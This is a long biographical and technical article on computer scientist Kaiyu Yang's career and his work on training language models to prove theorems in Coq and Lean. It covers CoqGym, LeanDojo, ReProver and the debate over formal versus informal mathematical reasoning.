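# Kaiyu Yang: career and work in machine learning for theorem proving

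## Career, collaborators and present role

Kaiyu Yang is a computer scientist who trains language models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Meta, where he worked before moving to a start-up in 2026, describes the aim of his research as AI "that can understand and reason about mathematics". He has pursued that aim mostly through Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean, software in which people write proofs as code. In *Position*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-checkable reasoning is indispensable to future AI for mathematics, to proving that software and hardware behave correctly, and to systems that generate answers with a guarantee that they are correct.

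### What a proof assistant checks

Coq and Lean are proof assistants. The user states a theorem in a formal language and then writes its proof as code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that for any two natural numbers, a + b equals b + a. The word `by` opens the proof. At that point the goal is to prove the equation, given that `a` and `b` are natural numbers. The second line is a tactic, a command that either closes the current goal or turns it into simpler ones. This tactic, `exact`, closes the goal by supplying a finished proof from `Nat.add_comm`, the already proved theorem that addition commutes. A premise is a theorem or definition that a proof step uses in this way. Lean's main community library, mathlib, contains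 a very large number of premises, and finding the right one is a large part of the work of writing a proof.

If a language model had written `Nat.mul_comm` instead, which is the same fact about multiplication, a hurried reader might miss the error. Lean would reject it, because a proof about multiplication does not prove an equation about addition. A proof in ordinary mathematical language (informal reasoning) needs a competent judge, and both people and models miss errors. Formal reasoning is written in a system like Lean, where a program checks the proof by applying fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

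The same machinery works for programs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, give the example of a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the one that appears only once. (The Yang in second place there is Ziran Yang; Kaiyu Yang is the seventh of ten authors.) Its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do, has two halves. The precondition P requires that every number in the list appear once or twice, and that exactly one appear once. The postcondition Q requires that the result be that number. For a program C, the theorem to prove is then

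∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)),

or in words: whenever the input x satisfies P, the output C(x) satisfies Q. A test suite tries the function on some lists. The theorem covers all of them.

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the statement as written, but it cannot check whether the statement is right, and a proof of a wrong statement is worth little. For example, if a specification omits the numbers that appear twice, some incorrect programs would still receive a valid certificate. Li and colleagues start from programs and specifications that already exist in Lean and leave the translation of informal requirements out of scope. Much of Yang's later work is about that translation, which researchers call autoformalization when software does it.

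### Tsinghua, Michigan and Princeton

Yang earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics at Tsinghua University. The Org, a career-data directory, dates them to 2012–2016, with an exchange at the Technical University of Munich in 2015. It also lists a master's in computer science at the University of Michigan from 2016 to 2018. Neither Yang's homepage nor Meta's profile mentions the Michigan degree, so it is the least certain entry in the chronology.

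The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral degrees and their supervisors, lists Yang's 2022 PhD from Princeton, supervised by Jia Deng, with a dissertation titled *Neurosymbolic Machine Learning for Reasoning*. "Neurosymbolic" means combining neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic systems, which manipulate expressions by explicit rules. An early biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes two lines of research: applying machine learning to symbolic tasks such as theorem proving, and putting symbolic components inside learned models so that they are easier to interpret and verify and need less data. The biography also mentions a Siebel Scholar award.

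CoqGym, a 2019 dataset and training environment for proving theorems in Coq, belongs to the first half. MetaQNL, which Yang and Deng published in 2023, belongs to the second. It is a symbolic language that can express both formal logic and ordinary sentences, with an algorithm that learns inference rules from examples rather than relying on handwritten ones.

Deng, Yang's supervisor, was also a regular collaborator who co-authored every work on Yang's homepage dated from 2016 to 2022. The first appeared two years before the start date The Org gives for Yang's doctorate. Two other Princeton researchers had narrower roles. Olga Russakovsky worked with Yang on image datasets, and Danqi Chen, who works on language, joined Yang and Deng on NLProofS (2022). NLProofS takes a hypothesis and a set of supporting facts in English and builds a tree of steps from the facts to the hypothesis. It used a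 verifier to guide its search, but the verifier was itself a trained model and could be wrong about a step. In the Coq work three years earlier, by contrast, the check was exact and the difficulty was finding a proof that would pass it.

### Computer vision and ImageNet

Yang's most widely used early work was on human pose estimation, the task of locating a person's joints in a picture, and was unrelated to proofs. *Stacked Hourglass Networks*, written with Alejandro Newell and Deng and published in 2016, presents a neural network design for this task. Each "hourglass" shrinks the image's features to a coarse scale, where the network can process the whole body at once, and then expands them again to place each joint precisely. The network stacks several hourglasses so that later ones can correct errors made by earlier ones. By Yang's own account, it is one of the most popular architectures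 for pose estimation and object detection, and the design did spread well beyond its first use.

Several of the papers that followed were about flaws in data. SpatialSense (2019) and Rel3D (2020) tested whether models can recognise spatial relations, such as one object being on or behind another. A model can score well on this task by guessing the most common relation, such as a cup being on a table, whatever the picture shows. For SpatialSense, Yang, Russakovsky and Deng asked human annotators to find relations that such guesses would get wrong. Rel3D, led by Ankit Goyal, used pairs of nearly identical scenes in which the relation holds in only one.

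Yang then worked on two studies of ImageNet, a labelled image collection widely used to train vision systems. Russakovsky, Deng and Fei-Fei Li were co-authors of both, and Deng and Li had helped create ImageNet. The first study, published in 2020 with Klint Qinami, examined ImageNet's labels for kinds of people and found fairness problems in the labels and in who appeared in the pictures. Yang and colleagues filtered the labels and proposed a way to balance the representation of demographic groups in the images. The second, published in 2022 with Jacqueline Yau, dealt with privacy. The team marked and obscured the human faces in ImageNet, then measured how this affected models trained on the altered images. Obscuring the faces did not hurt image classification or transfer learning, where a model trained on ImageNet is adapted to another task, though it would affect systems designed to analyse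 faces.

The vision papers and the work on theorem proving face a similar problem. A system can earn credit without doing what it is supposed to do, either by exploiting shortcuts in a dataset or by producing a proof that merely looks right. The vision papers dealt with this by repairing the data. In theorem proving, the kernel checks every attempt, which solves part of the problem.

### Caltech and Meta

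After Princeton, Yang was a postdoctoral researcher at the California Institute of Technology, from September 2022 to May 2024 according to The Org. Underline's biography says Yang worked with Anima Anandkumar in the Computing and Mathematical Sciences department. The biographical paragraph on Yang's later homepage names Yisong Yue and Swarat Chaudhuri as colleagues there, but not Anandkumar.

Yang has published with all three. Anandkumar is the senior author of LeanDojo (2023), the open-source toolkit, benchmark and prover that moved Yang's work from Coq to Lean, and of Lean Copilot, which runs language models inside Lean to suggest proof steps while a person works. She also co-wrote *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024), for which Yang and colleagues translated the first book of Euclid's *Elements* into Lean by hand as a test for automatic translators, and found ambiguities in Euclid.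 Yue is a co-author of SciInstruct, a 2024 training set of college-level science and mathematics that includes formal proofs. Chaudhuri co-wrote the 2025 position paper and Lean Finder, a search engine for mathlib that tries to match a mathematician's meaning as well as their wording. The later biography therefore probably reflects how the collaboration developed, and there is no need to pick one host over the other.

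Students did much of this work. Peiyang Song, an undergraduate whom Yang mentored, was first author of Lean Copilot and co-wrote LeanDojo. Two more of Yang's mentees, Rahul Chalamala and Shixing Yu, also co-wrote LeanDojo. Zhaoyu Li, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, led a 2024 survey of deep learning for theorem proving and was co-first author of a 2025 paper on olympiad inequalities, which Yang co-advised.

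Yang then joined Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) in New York as a research scientist. Yang's Meta profile and homepage both list the position and the city. Only The Org gives a starting month, May 2024.

Yang worked with a wider range of collaborators during his years at Meta. With Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, he worked on the position paper and on Verina, a benchmark for verifiable code generation, where a model must produce a program, its specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. He also contributed to the Goedel series of open theorem-proving models with a group at Princeton that includes Chi Jin, Sanjeev Arora and, again, Danqi Chen. Yang was first author of CoqGym, LeanDojo and the position paper, but he was one contributor among many on the Goedel provers. Yong Lin and Shange Tang head the author lists of the first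 two, and Zenan Li and Ziran Yang share first place on *Goedel-Code-Prover*. The Goedel results are therefore better evidence about the approach Kaiyu Yang advocates than about his individual contribution.

### MiroMind and Apodex

On 12 March 2026, MiroMind (2026) announced that Yang had joined from Meta as Lead Scientist of its Verifiable AI Lab. MiroMind is an AI company headquartered in Redwood City, California, and founded by the internet entrepreneur Tianqiao Chen. In the same announcement, it reported the appointments of Simon Du, of the University of Washington, for reasoning models and training, and Bo An, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, for the systems that run AI agents.

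MiroMind said Yang would set up and run the lab, which would have two lines of research, "verifiable reasoning and verifiable generation". The company lists code, mathematical proof and complex reasoning as the applications, and wants the lab to turn its research into products with machine-checkable guarantees of correctness. This description comes from a company that was recruiting, and the lab did not yet exist, so it is evidence only of what MiroMind intended.

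Yang's later affiliation is less clear. Yang's homepage still listed FAIR as the employer in April 2026, as did Meta's profile in August, but such pages are often out of date, so they are weak evidence against an announcement that Yang had left. *Goedel-Code-Prover*, in a version available in August 2026, lists Yang's affiliation as Apodex rather than Meta or MiroMind.

Apodex is also Chen's company. *最快半年AI跑通自进化*, an interview published in July 2026 by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, describes it as a firm that Chen founded, funded and personally leads. One of the two chief scientists in the interview is Simon Du, whose field there is reasoning models and training, the same remit MiroMind had announced in March. Both companies call their product the "Heavy Duty Solver". MiroMind publicised a talk by Chen in October 2025 on "Discoverative" Intelligence, and Apodex uses the same word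 in the title of the technical report for its first model, released by June 2026.

This evidence makes it likely that Apodex is MiroMind's successor in some form, but doesn't establish whether it is a new company or the old one renamed. Chen had been reorganising for months. In January 2026 MiroMind's *Realignment of Operational Focus and International Compliance Standards* announced the departure of a technical adviser, Jifeng Dai, and promised tighter compliance in the countries where the company operates. In April Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus* reported that Chen was strictly separating his Chinese and US businesses after the trouble over Meta's purchase of Manus, another AI start-up. That separation could equally have led to a new company or a new name. In November TMTPost's *陈天桥最新演讲*, a report on a speech by Chen in San Francisco, called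 Apodex newly founded and put its scientific staff at about 150. "Newly founded" suggests a separate company, but a journalist might well use the phrase for a relaunch.

Based on the paper, Yang appears to be affiliated with Apodex as of late 2026. Yang's last announced title was Lead Scientist of MiroMind's Verifiable AI Lab, but it has not been confirmed whether the lab and the title moved to Apodex.

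The move also puts Yang in a company where "verification" usually means something looser than a kernel check. Apodex's first model, Apodex-1.0, is built for research questions. In its most powerful mode, some AI agents gather evidence, others check it, and a "global verifier" reasons over their findings before it gives the answer. Because the checkers are language models, this is, in theorem-proving terms, informal reasoning with extra reviewers, and those reviewers can miss errors. TMTPost reported that, in the November speech, Chen said adding a critic from the same model family made final performance about 12% worse, while a critic from a different family improved it by about 19%. The explanation offered was that related models share blind spots.

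Lean's kernel has no such similarity to the model whose proof it checks, but its field of application is narrow. Du told TMTPost that mathematics can use Lean and code can use unit tests, but that many questions still depend on human judgement and may have no simply right or wrong answer. Apodex uses its team of agents for those questions.

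## Teaching models to prove theorems: CoqGym and LeanDojo

In *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, Yang and Deng (2019) describe the goal of a tool that would automatically prove a theorem stated by a user. They argue that such a tool would matter for mathematics, software verification and hardware design, but that the automatic provers of the day were far from achieving this. Those provers turn the theorem's negation into a list of simple logical clauses and combine the clauses until they reach a contradiction. The clauses for even a simple formula can be long and unreadable. A person proving that 0 + 1 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 would instead decide to use induction, prove the case n = 0, and then simplify what is left.

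Proof assistants let people work at that higher level, but someone has to enter each tactic by hand. This work had produced many proofs written by experts, and Yang and Deng saw that a model could learn to imitate them.

Yang gave a broader reason in the abstract of a 2022 talk before the dissertation defence. Yang described physics as building symbolic models of nature, and held that machine learning could not yet build models as compact and powerful (Princeton University, *Kaiyu Yang will present his Pre FPO on Tuesday, February 22, 2022*, 2022). These are arguments for the problem's importance, and they don't explain why a student who began in computer vision took it up.

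### CoqGym and ASTactic

CoqGym contains 70,856 human-written proofs from 123 open-source Coq projects, in fields from pure mathematics to programming languages. Most earlier datasets of this kind had at most a few thousand theorems. A Coq proof lists the tactics but not the goals they act on, so Yang and Deng modified Coq to record the goal at each step, the local assumptions (such as an induction hypothesis), and every theorem and definition available at that point. They did not change Coq's proof checker, so their modifications could not cause it to accept an invalid proof.

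The average proof has 9.1 steps, and the average step has about 10,350 premises available from the surrounding code. Yang and Deng split the data by project, so no project supplied both training and test theorems. They also extracted about 410,000 short synthetic proofs from the longer ones but did not use them for their own model.

That model, ASTactic, differed from its predecessors in how it produced a tactic. Earlier systems chose from a fixed list, which is a serious restriction when a tactic can take almost any expression as an argument. ASTactic builds each tactic as an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the grammatical structure of a line of code. Take `rewrite IHa'`, which rewrites the goal using an induction hypothesis called `IHa'`. The model works as follows:

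1. A neural network converts the goal and the premises, which are themselves trees, into vectors.
2. Starting from a single node, the model picks a grammar rule. Here the rule makes the tactic a `rewrite`, with one branch for the premise and another for where to apply it.
3. The model expands the branches one at a time. When a branch needs a premise, it scores the premises it has been given and picks one, so it cannot make up a name.

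To find a whole proof, the system samples up to 20 tactics at each step, runs them in Coq, and backtracks from dead ends. It has a limit of ten minutes and 300 tactics per theorem.

ASTactic alone proved 12.2% of the 13,137 test theorems, compared with 4.9% for the best of Coq's simple built-in tactics. The `hammer` tactic, which passes the goal to four established external provers, proved 24.8% when given ten minutes. Combining ASTactic with `hammer` proved 30.0%. In the combined system, `hammer` first tries to finish the current goal, and if it fails, ASTactic breaks the goal into smaller ones.

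The combined score is more informative. On its own, ASTactic did about half as well as tools that had taken years to engineer, but together they proved theorems that those tools had missed. This suggests that ASTactic had learned something useful about how to divide up a problem. Its obvious weakness was that it used at most ten of the thousands of premises available from the surrounding code. Yang and Deng left choosing among the rest to future research.

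### Checkable steps in ordinary language

Before returning to that problem, Yang tried to make reasoning in English more rigorous. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) presents NLProofS, which uses a trained verifier to rate each proof by its weakest step and searches for the proof with the best rating. This raised the share of fully correct proofs from 27.7% to 33.3% on a version of EntailmentBank, a set of human-written proofs, with irrelevant facts mixed in. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (Yang and Deng, 2021) gets closer to a real proof check with MetaQNL, whose rules are sentences with gaps. For example, one rule infers "The elephant [Y]" from "The elephant is [X]" and "If something is [X] then it [Y]". A program can check mechanically that a proof follows such rules, but a proof that follows a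 badly learned rule would still pass.

### LeanDojo: getting data out of Lean

By 2023 several groups had trained language models to prove theorems, but outsiders could do little with the results. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) reported that none of these provers was open source. The models relied on private pretraining data and were expensive to train. In slides for a 2023 tutorial, Yang (2023) listed computing times of about 1,000 to 48,000 hours for six of them. LeanDojo was meant to give outsiders a starting point. It included a tool for extracting data from Lean, a way for programs to interact with Lean, a benchmark, and a prover called ReProver.

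Yang's example in the slides is a proof that the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number, or gcd n n = n. Lean's library defines gcd by Euclid's algorithm. If the first number is 0, the answer is the second number y. If the first number is x + 1, the answer is the gcd of y % (x + 1) and x + 1, where % gives the remainder after division. The proof takes five tactics:

| Goal | Tactic | Effect |
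|---|---|---|
| gcd n n = n | `cases n` | Splits the goal into a case for 0 and a case for k + 1 |
| gcd 0 0 = 0 | `unfold gcd` | Closes the case for 0, by the definition |
| gcd (k + 1) (k + 1) = k + 1 | `unfold gcd` | Turns the left side into gcd ((k + 1) % (k + 1)) (k + 1) |
| gcd ((k + 1) % (k + 1)) (k + 1) = k + 1 | `rewrite mod_self` | Replaces the remainder with 0 |
| gcd 0 (k + 1) = k + 1 | `apply gcd_zero_left` | Closes the goal, which completes the proof |

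The source file contains only the middle column, the tactics. A model that learns to choose tactics also needs the left column, because the goal is its input when it has to prove a new theorem. LeanDojo runs the proof and records the state before and after each tactic.

LeanDojo also identifies the premises used in a proof. `mod_self`, for example, is a theorem from a different file, which states that any number leaves remainder 0 when divided by itself. Its full name is `nat.mod_self`, but people usually write the short form, which several theorems may share. Lean determines which theorem is meant but does not export the result, so Yang and colleagues modified Lean to log it, along with the place where each premise is defined. They used the modified version only to extract data, not to check proofs.

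Applied to mathlib, the tool produced a benchmark of 98,734 theorems with their proofs, containing 217,776 tactics and drawing on a library of 130,262 premises. (The slides give 129,243 as the number of premises. That is actually the number of tactics that use at least one.)

### Letting a program talk to Lean

A prover also has to test tactics. LeanDojo provides two main commands for this. One takes a theorem and returns the starting proof state. The other takes a state and a tactic and returns either the new state or an error.

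When Yang and colleagues gave correct human proofs to an existing tool, lean-gym, it rejected 21.1% of them. Lean-gym set up the environment slightly differently from the original, so a short name could refer to the wrong theorem. LeanDojo runs its code exactly where the original proof stood, which cut the error rate to 1.4%. False rejections lower a prover's score and, if the prover learns by trial and error, also penalise it for correct proofs.

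As a demonstration, the team connected ChatGPT to LeanDojo. When asked to prove that a + b + c = a + c + b, the GPT-3.5 version made a series of legal rewrites that led back to the original equation, then claimed to have proved the theorem. LeanDojo's feedback showed that the proof was unfinished. The GPT-4 version completed this proof, but ChatGPT failed on most of the theorems the team tried.

### How ReProver finds a proof

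ReProver (short for "retrieval-augmented prover") addresses the problem ASTactic left open. It looks up premises that might help before writing a tactic.

It starts by encoding the current state, meaning the goal and its local assumptions, as a vector f(s). The same network has already turned each premise p into a vector f(p). The system then ranks premises by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

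similarity(s, p) = f(s) · f(p) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(p)‖)

During training, Yang and colleagues pushed this number towards 1 for a premise that the human proof used at that point and towards 0 for others. Early versions often retrieved the wrong premise from the right file, so the team included such premises among the negative examples.

ReProver searches only the premises a proof can use, which are those defined earlier in the same file or in files it imports. LeanDojo can work out which premises qualify, reducing the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160. In the gcd proof, this restriction would also stop the model from using `gcd_self` to prove `gcd_zero_left`, because `gcd_self` comes later.

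The system places the 100 best matches next to the state and cuts the text off at a fixed length, which in practice leaves room for only 10 to 15 premises. ByT5, a language model with 299 million parameters, takes this text as input and proposes 64 tactics. At the fourth line of the gcd table, for example, a good retrieval would include `mod_self` in the input, so the model would only have to use it. Without retrieval, the model would need to have learned in training that a theorem of that name exists.

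Lean runs the proposed tactics, and each one that works leads to a new state. ReProver always continues from the state reached by the tactics the model assigned the highest combined probability. It stops when no goals remain or ten minutes have passed.

On a random split of the data, the top ten retrieved results included only 38.4% of the premises that the human proofs used. BM25, a standard keyword-search method, found 17.2%.

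### Results, and a harder test

Yang and colleagues compared ReProver with the same kind of model without retrieval, with GPT-4, and with `tidy`, a mathlib tactic that applies hand-written heuristics. Each prover had one attempt per theorem.

| Prover | Random split | Split with new premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
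| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

The second column gives scores on a harder split of the data, which Yang and colleagues added because mathlib is repetitive. It often contains runs of similar theorems about one concept, and their proofs may be nearly or exactly the same. For example, two neighbouring lemmas about quaternions, a kind of four-dimensional number, have identical one-line proofs. If a random split puts one in the training data and the other in the test set, a model can prove the test theorem by copying. The kernel will accept the copied proof because it is valid. In the harder split, every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. ReProver's score fell by almost half on this split, and Yang and colleagues argued that the field should pay more attention to scores on splits like it.

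Retrieval added only 3.6 percentage points on the random split and 3.1 on the harder one. ReProver kept most of its lead over GPT-4 without retrieval, so the lead must have come mainly from training on mathlib proofs. The comparison was a little unfair to GPT-4, which had to suggest 35 tactics for each state with no examples or retrieved premises. Yang and colleagues called their prompting "quite naive". On the other hand, GPT-4 might have seen some of the answers in training.

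These scores come from a small model and the 2023 version of GPT-4. Later provers, many of which write a whole proof at once, have scored far higher.

### What openness bought, and LeanDojo's limits

Training ReProver took five days on a single GPU, so an ordinary university group could do it. Training was this short partly because the team started from a general-purpose public model and skipped the compute-intensive pretraining on mathematics and code that earlier provers had used.

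Yang and colleagues could not run any earlier Lean prover on their benchmark because the code and data were private. Nor could they fairly compare published scores, which came from older versions of mathlib and different tools for interacting with Lean. The closest comparison was on MiniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems, where ReProver solved 26.5%. An earlier prover from Polu and colleagues had solved 25.9% without reinforcement learning and 29.6% with it. Lean-gym's code, by contrast, was open, so the team could find out why it was rejecting correct proofs.

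ReProver found the first Lean proofs of 39 theorems in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, and the team contributed them to the project. An unexpectedly easy proof can be a sign that a theorem was stated incorrectly, and the contributions helped ProofNet's maintainers find and fix mistakes in the formal statements of seven theorems.

LeanDojo's design had limits. Yang and colleagues chose simplicity over performance, and ReProver learned only from finished human proofs. Those proofs are scarce by the standards of language-model training, and they omit the failed attempts that might show how the author found the answer. ByT5 reads text byte by byte, which makes its inputs long and partly explains why so few premises fit. Models trained on one body of mathematics also often did badly on another.

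In *LeanDojo-v2*, a project from Anandkumar's group that did not involve Yang, Hsiang, George and colleagues (2026) observe that many research tools for Lean may be out of date and take real effort to maintain. Their replacement keeps LeanDojo's data extraction and can still train ReProver's retriever, but it uses a different tool, Pantograph, to run tactics and search for proofs. It also lets users call much larger models over the internet.

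### Lean Copilot and LeanEuclid

ReProver ran on a server without user interaction, so it was of little use to a mathematician halfway through a proof. *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) made it possible to run such models inside Lean, even on a laptop without a GPU. When the user types `suggest_tactics` like an ordinary tactic, Lean Copilot gets candidates from the model, tries each one, and shows only those that run without an error. The `search_proof` command looks for a complete proof by adding the model's suggestions to Aesop, Lean's existing rule-based search tool.

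On 168 theorems from an introductory textbook, `search_proof` automated 74.2% of the proof steps on average, compared with 40.1% for Aesop with its default rules. Song and colleagues simulated a user by entering the textbook's own proof one tactic at a time until the tool could finish the rest. The result shows how much of a proof the tool could complete once someone was on the right track, but is weaker evidence of how much time it would save a person who was stuck.

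All of these systems start from a theorem already stated in Coq or Lean. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LeanEuclid, a benchmark that tests the earlier step of translating ordinary mathematical text into formal language. It has 173 problems, 48 from the first book of Euclid's *Elements* and 125 from a modern collection. Yang began thinking about the project at Princeton, and the acknowledgements credit Deng with helping to shape the idea.

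Euclid is harder to translate than he looks, because his proofs lean on the diagrams. In his very first proposition he draws two circles and uses the point where they cross, without proving that they do cross. The picture makes it obvious, but Lean needs a reason. Murphy and colleagues gave such gaps to an automatic solver, so that a language model had to translate only the steps Euclid wrote down. (Lean could not fully certify the solver's answers, so this part of the check was weaker than a pure kernel check.)

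Translated theorem statements are difficult to grade because one theorem can have many correct formal versions, so they had the same solver try to prove that the model's version and the human version imply each other. In a sample of 86 translations, people agreed with all 16 that the solver accepted and found that it had wrongly rejected 3 of the other 70. By this measure, GPT-4 translated 18.9% of the statements correctly after seeing five examples, and a version that could also see the diagrams reached 21.0%.

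Those tests date from January 2024, and geometry in Lean has advanced a lot since. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad into formal statements and proves them. Of 43 past problems, it proved 29 using its own translations. It found counterexamples to its translations of the other 14, and proved all 14 after experts corrected them.

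## The argument for formal reasoning and the case for informal reasoning

When Yang built CoqGym, LeanDojo and LeanEuclid, he assumed that proofs are worth the trouble of writing in code. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, which he released with Poesia and other colleagues in December 2024, explains why. The machine-learning conference ICML published a version in July 2025 in its track for position papers, which argue for a view.

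They accept that language models trained on ordinary mathematical text have become very good at school mathematics, but they doubt whether the same approach will work for research.

### Why text might not be enough

Their example of the recipe is NuminaMath, a model that won a competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 unpublished high-school problems. Its makers took a model already trained on mathematical web pages and trained it further, first on 860,000 problems with worked solutions and then on solutions that use a Python program for the calculations.

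Every stage depends on good data, and Yang and colleagues argue that advanced mathematics doesn't have enough of it. School problems with solutions are easy to find online and easy to write. Nobody can produce the same kind of data for research mathematics, because research problems, almost by definition, don't have thousands of similar solved examples.

They also argue that answers to advanced problems are hard to mark. Most answers on school mathematics tests are numbers, which a program can compare with the correct ones, but research problems usually require proofs. Even experts struggle to check long proofs, and language models make this harder because their mistakes look plausible. As of 2024, researchers had tried having models check their own work, with mixed results.

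A formal system is supposed to help with both problems. Lean does the marking, and each proof that it accepts can become training data without anyone having to write it. Researchers call the resulting loop expert iteration:

1. The model attempts a batch of theorems that it has not yet proved.
2. Lean checks the attempts.
3. The researchers train the model on the proofs that passed, and the loop starts again.

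Google DeepMind's AlphaProof ran this loop on a hundred million formal statements, translated from a million olympiad-style problems, and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Many automatic translations are wrong, but AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so it could learn even from a mistranslated one.

The marking premise matters more than the data premise. Yang drew a related distinction in a Berkeley lecture in April 2025. According to notes on the lecture, *Language models for autoformalization and theorem proving*, training on worked solutions depends on data, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) depends on answers that can be verified. A model with a reliable marker can produce much of its own practice material. This also applies to models that reason in prose, as long as a program can check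 the answers, but these models have trouble with proofs.

The shortage of training data, taken alone, weakens the case for formal reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite a collection of proofs in six formal languages that came to only 500 megabytes, far less than the Python code available for training. Their argument therefore depends on formal systems generating new data, and they acknowledge how uncertain this was. Gains from expert iteration tended to shrink after a few rounds. AlphaProof started from a million problems written by people, and a new field of research has no such collection. A system could instead practise on conjectures it invents. Minimo did this, but only in small domains with a few dozen axioms, and its progress began to level off within five rounds.

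### "Complementary" and "indispensable"

Yang and colleagues call the formal approach indispensable, but they also call it "complementary" to the informal approach and say it should not replace informal reasoning. These claims are compatible because a future system might do most of its reasoning in prose and still need a formal part. On his homepage, Yang uses the weaker phrase "arguably indispensable".

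Yang (2024) announced the paper to Lean users on 24 December in a forum post, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, and predicted there that combining formal and informal reasoning would be important for verifiable code as well as mathematics.

### The milestones

Yang and colleagues borrowed the idea of numbered levels from self-driving cars and drew up five scales to measure progress. The last column gives their view of the state of the art in late 2024.

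| Area | Lowest level | Highest level | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 0: check a formal proof | 5: solve problems and discover mathematics beyond the human level | Level 3: simple theorems in any field |
| Verified reasoning in ordinary language | 0: reason step by step with no check | 4: reason rigorously about everyday tasks, such as planning a trip | Level 2: use tools for calculation |
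| Autoformalization | 0: store mathematics that people have formalized | 5: invent definitions that make proofs simpler | Part of level 1: plausible translations, but no good system for collecting corrections |
| Conjecturing | 0: suggest lemmas for a given theorem | 2: make interesting conjectures in new fields | Level 1, in small domains only |
| Verified software and hardware | 0: write code with no proof | 4: help people write and debug specifications | Part of level 1: GPT-4o proved about 35% of one set of simple properties |

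The step from level 3 to level 4 in theorem proving is larger than it looks. Benchmarks such as CoqGym and LeanDojo give the prover a true statement and a fixed library, but a person formalizing a recent paper has to choose the definitions and break the main result into lemmas before proving anything. A level 4 system would do this unaided. Yang and colleagues suggested testing this ability on the recorded history of real Lean projects.

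They considered level 5 out of reach for any system of the time, and AI has since solved open problems. In one of the paper's easier claims to test, they predicted that AI would make any discoveries of its own in a formal system, because checking them would otherwise take too much work.

### From mathematics to software and hardware

Formal verification of programs long predates language models, but it takes so much work that people have mostly reserved it for systems where failure would be very serious. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took more than 20 person-years. Yang and colleagues hope that AI can do enough of this work to make verified software common. AI-written code makes verification more urgent because it can contain bugs and security holes, and its users may not understand it.

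They describe two ways to produce such code. One is to write and verify a program in Coq or Lean, then compile it into faster code. The other is to have a model write code and proof together in a language designed for verification, such as Dafny.

Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to software verification. A mathematical theorem usually concerns objects that mathematicians have defined and studied for years, whereas a theorem about software concerns one particular program, which its developers may soon change. Proofs about software are also more repetitive, with many separate cases.

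Someone must also write the specification, which can be too strong as well as too weak. Yang and colleagues rank help with specifications highest on their scale, above maintaining proofs as a system changes. Translating a program from one language to another avoids most of the difficulty, because the new program must behave the same way as the old one, which serves as the specification. For other tasks, the field lacked even a good benchmark for generating code and specifications together, a gap that Yang's later work on Verina addressed.

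Yang's public statements on AI safety, from the December 2024 paper and forum post to his homepage, concern correctness, security and reliability. He takes no position in them on alignment or governance. Others make a broader claim for the same technology. Szegedy, for example, presents formal reasoning as a path to AI safety in the TWIML AI podcast interview *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*.

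### The case for ordinary language

Supporters of informal reasoning can draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of data. Textbooks, papers and lecture notes contain far more mathematics than formal libraries do. Yang and colleagues counted about 161,000 theorems in Mathlib in late 2024, and Ju and Dong's survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) put the number above 250,000 a year later. Despite this rapid growth, Mathlib is still small by the standards of language-model training. A model restricted to formal proofs would not learn from most of what people have written about mathematics, including their explanations of why a proof works.

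Informal reasoning also doesn't require translating problems into a formal language. For AlphaProof's olympiad attempt in 2024, human experts did that translation, and the set left out combinatorics, which is hard to formalize. A model that reads and writes ordinary language can work from the same problem statements as the human contestants.

In the December version of their position paper, Yang and colleagues had asked whether scaling up the informal approach would ever be enough for IMO problems. It turned out to be enough in 2025, when Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the IMO with purely natural-language reasoning, as Ju and Dong report. OpenAI also announced a gold-level score for an experimental model that wrote its proofs in prose. Yang and colleagues had presented their paper at ICML on 15 July, only days before the announcements.

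The results were weaker evidence against the premise about grading. People graded the olympiad proofs, which is manageable for six problems but not for the thousands of attempts a model might make in training or research.

Models that reason in prose were also doing well on university-level questions. Ju and Dong asked experts to mark five models' answers to 100 questions from undergraduate final exams at Peking University. GPT-4 averaged 59.6 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 94.2. On 58 problems from the university's PhD qualifying exams, o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, averaged 84.4. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, and exam questions are known to have answers, so the scores are better evidence of ability in coursework than in research. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

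The other argument for informal reasoning is generality. In a Washington Post article about an eighty-year-old mathematical puzzle, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said that a general model had solved it without human input or fine-tuning for mathematics. Bubeck works for the company that built the model, but if general training is enough, companies would have less reason to build separate mathematical systems, and improvements made for other purposes would also help with mathematics.

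### Reasoning in prose, proving in Lean

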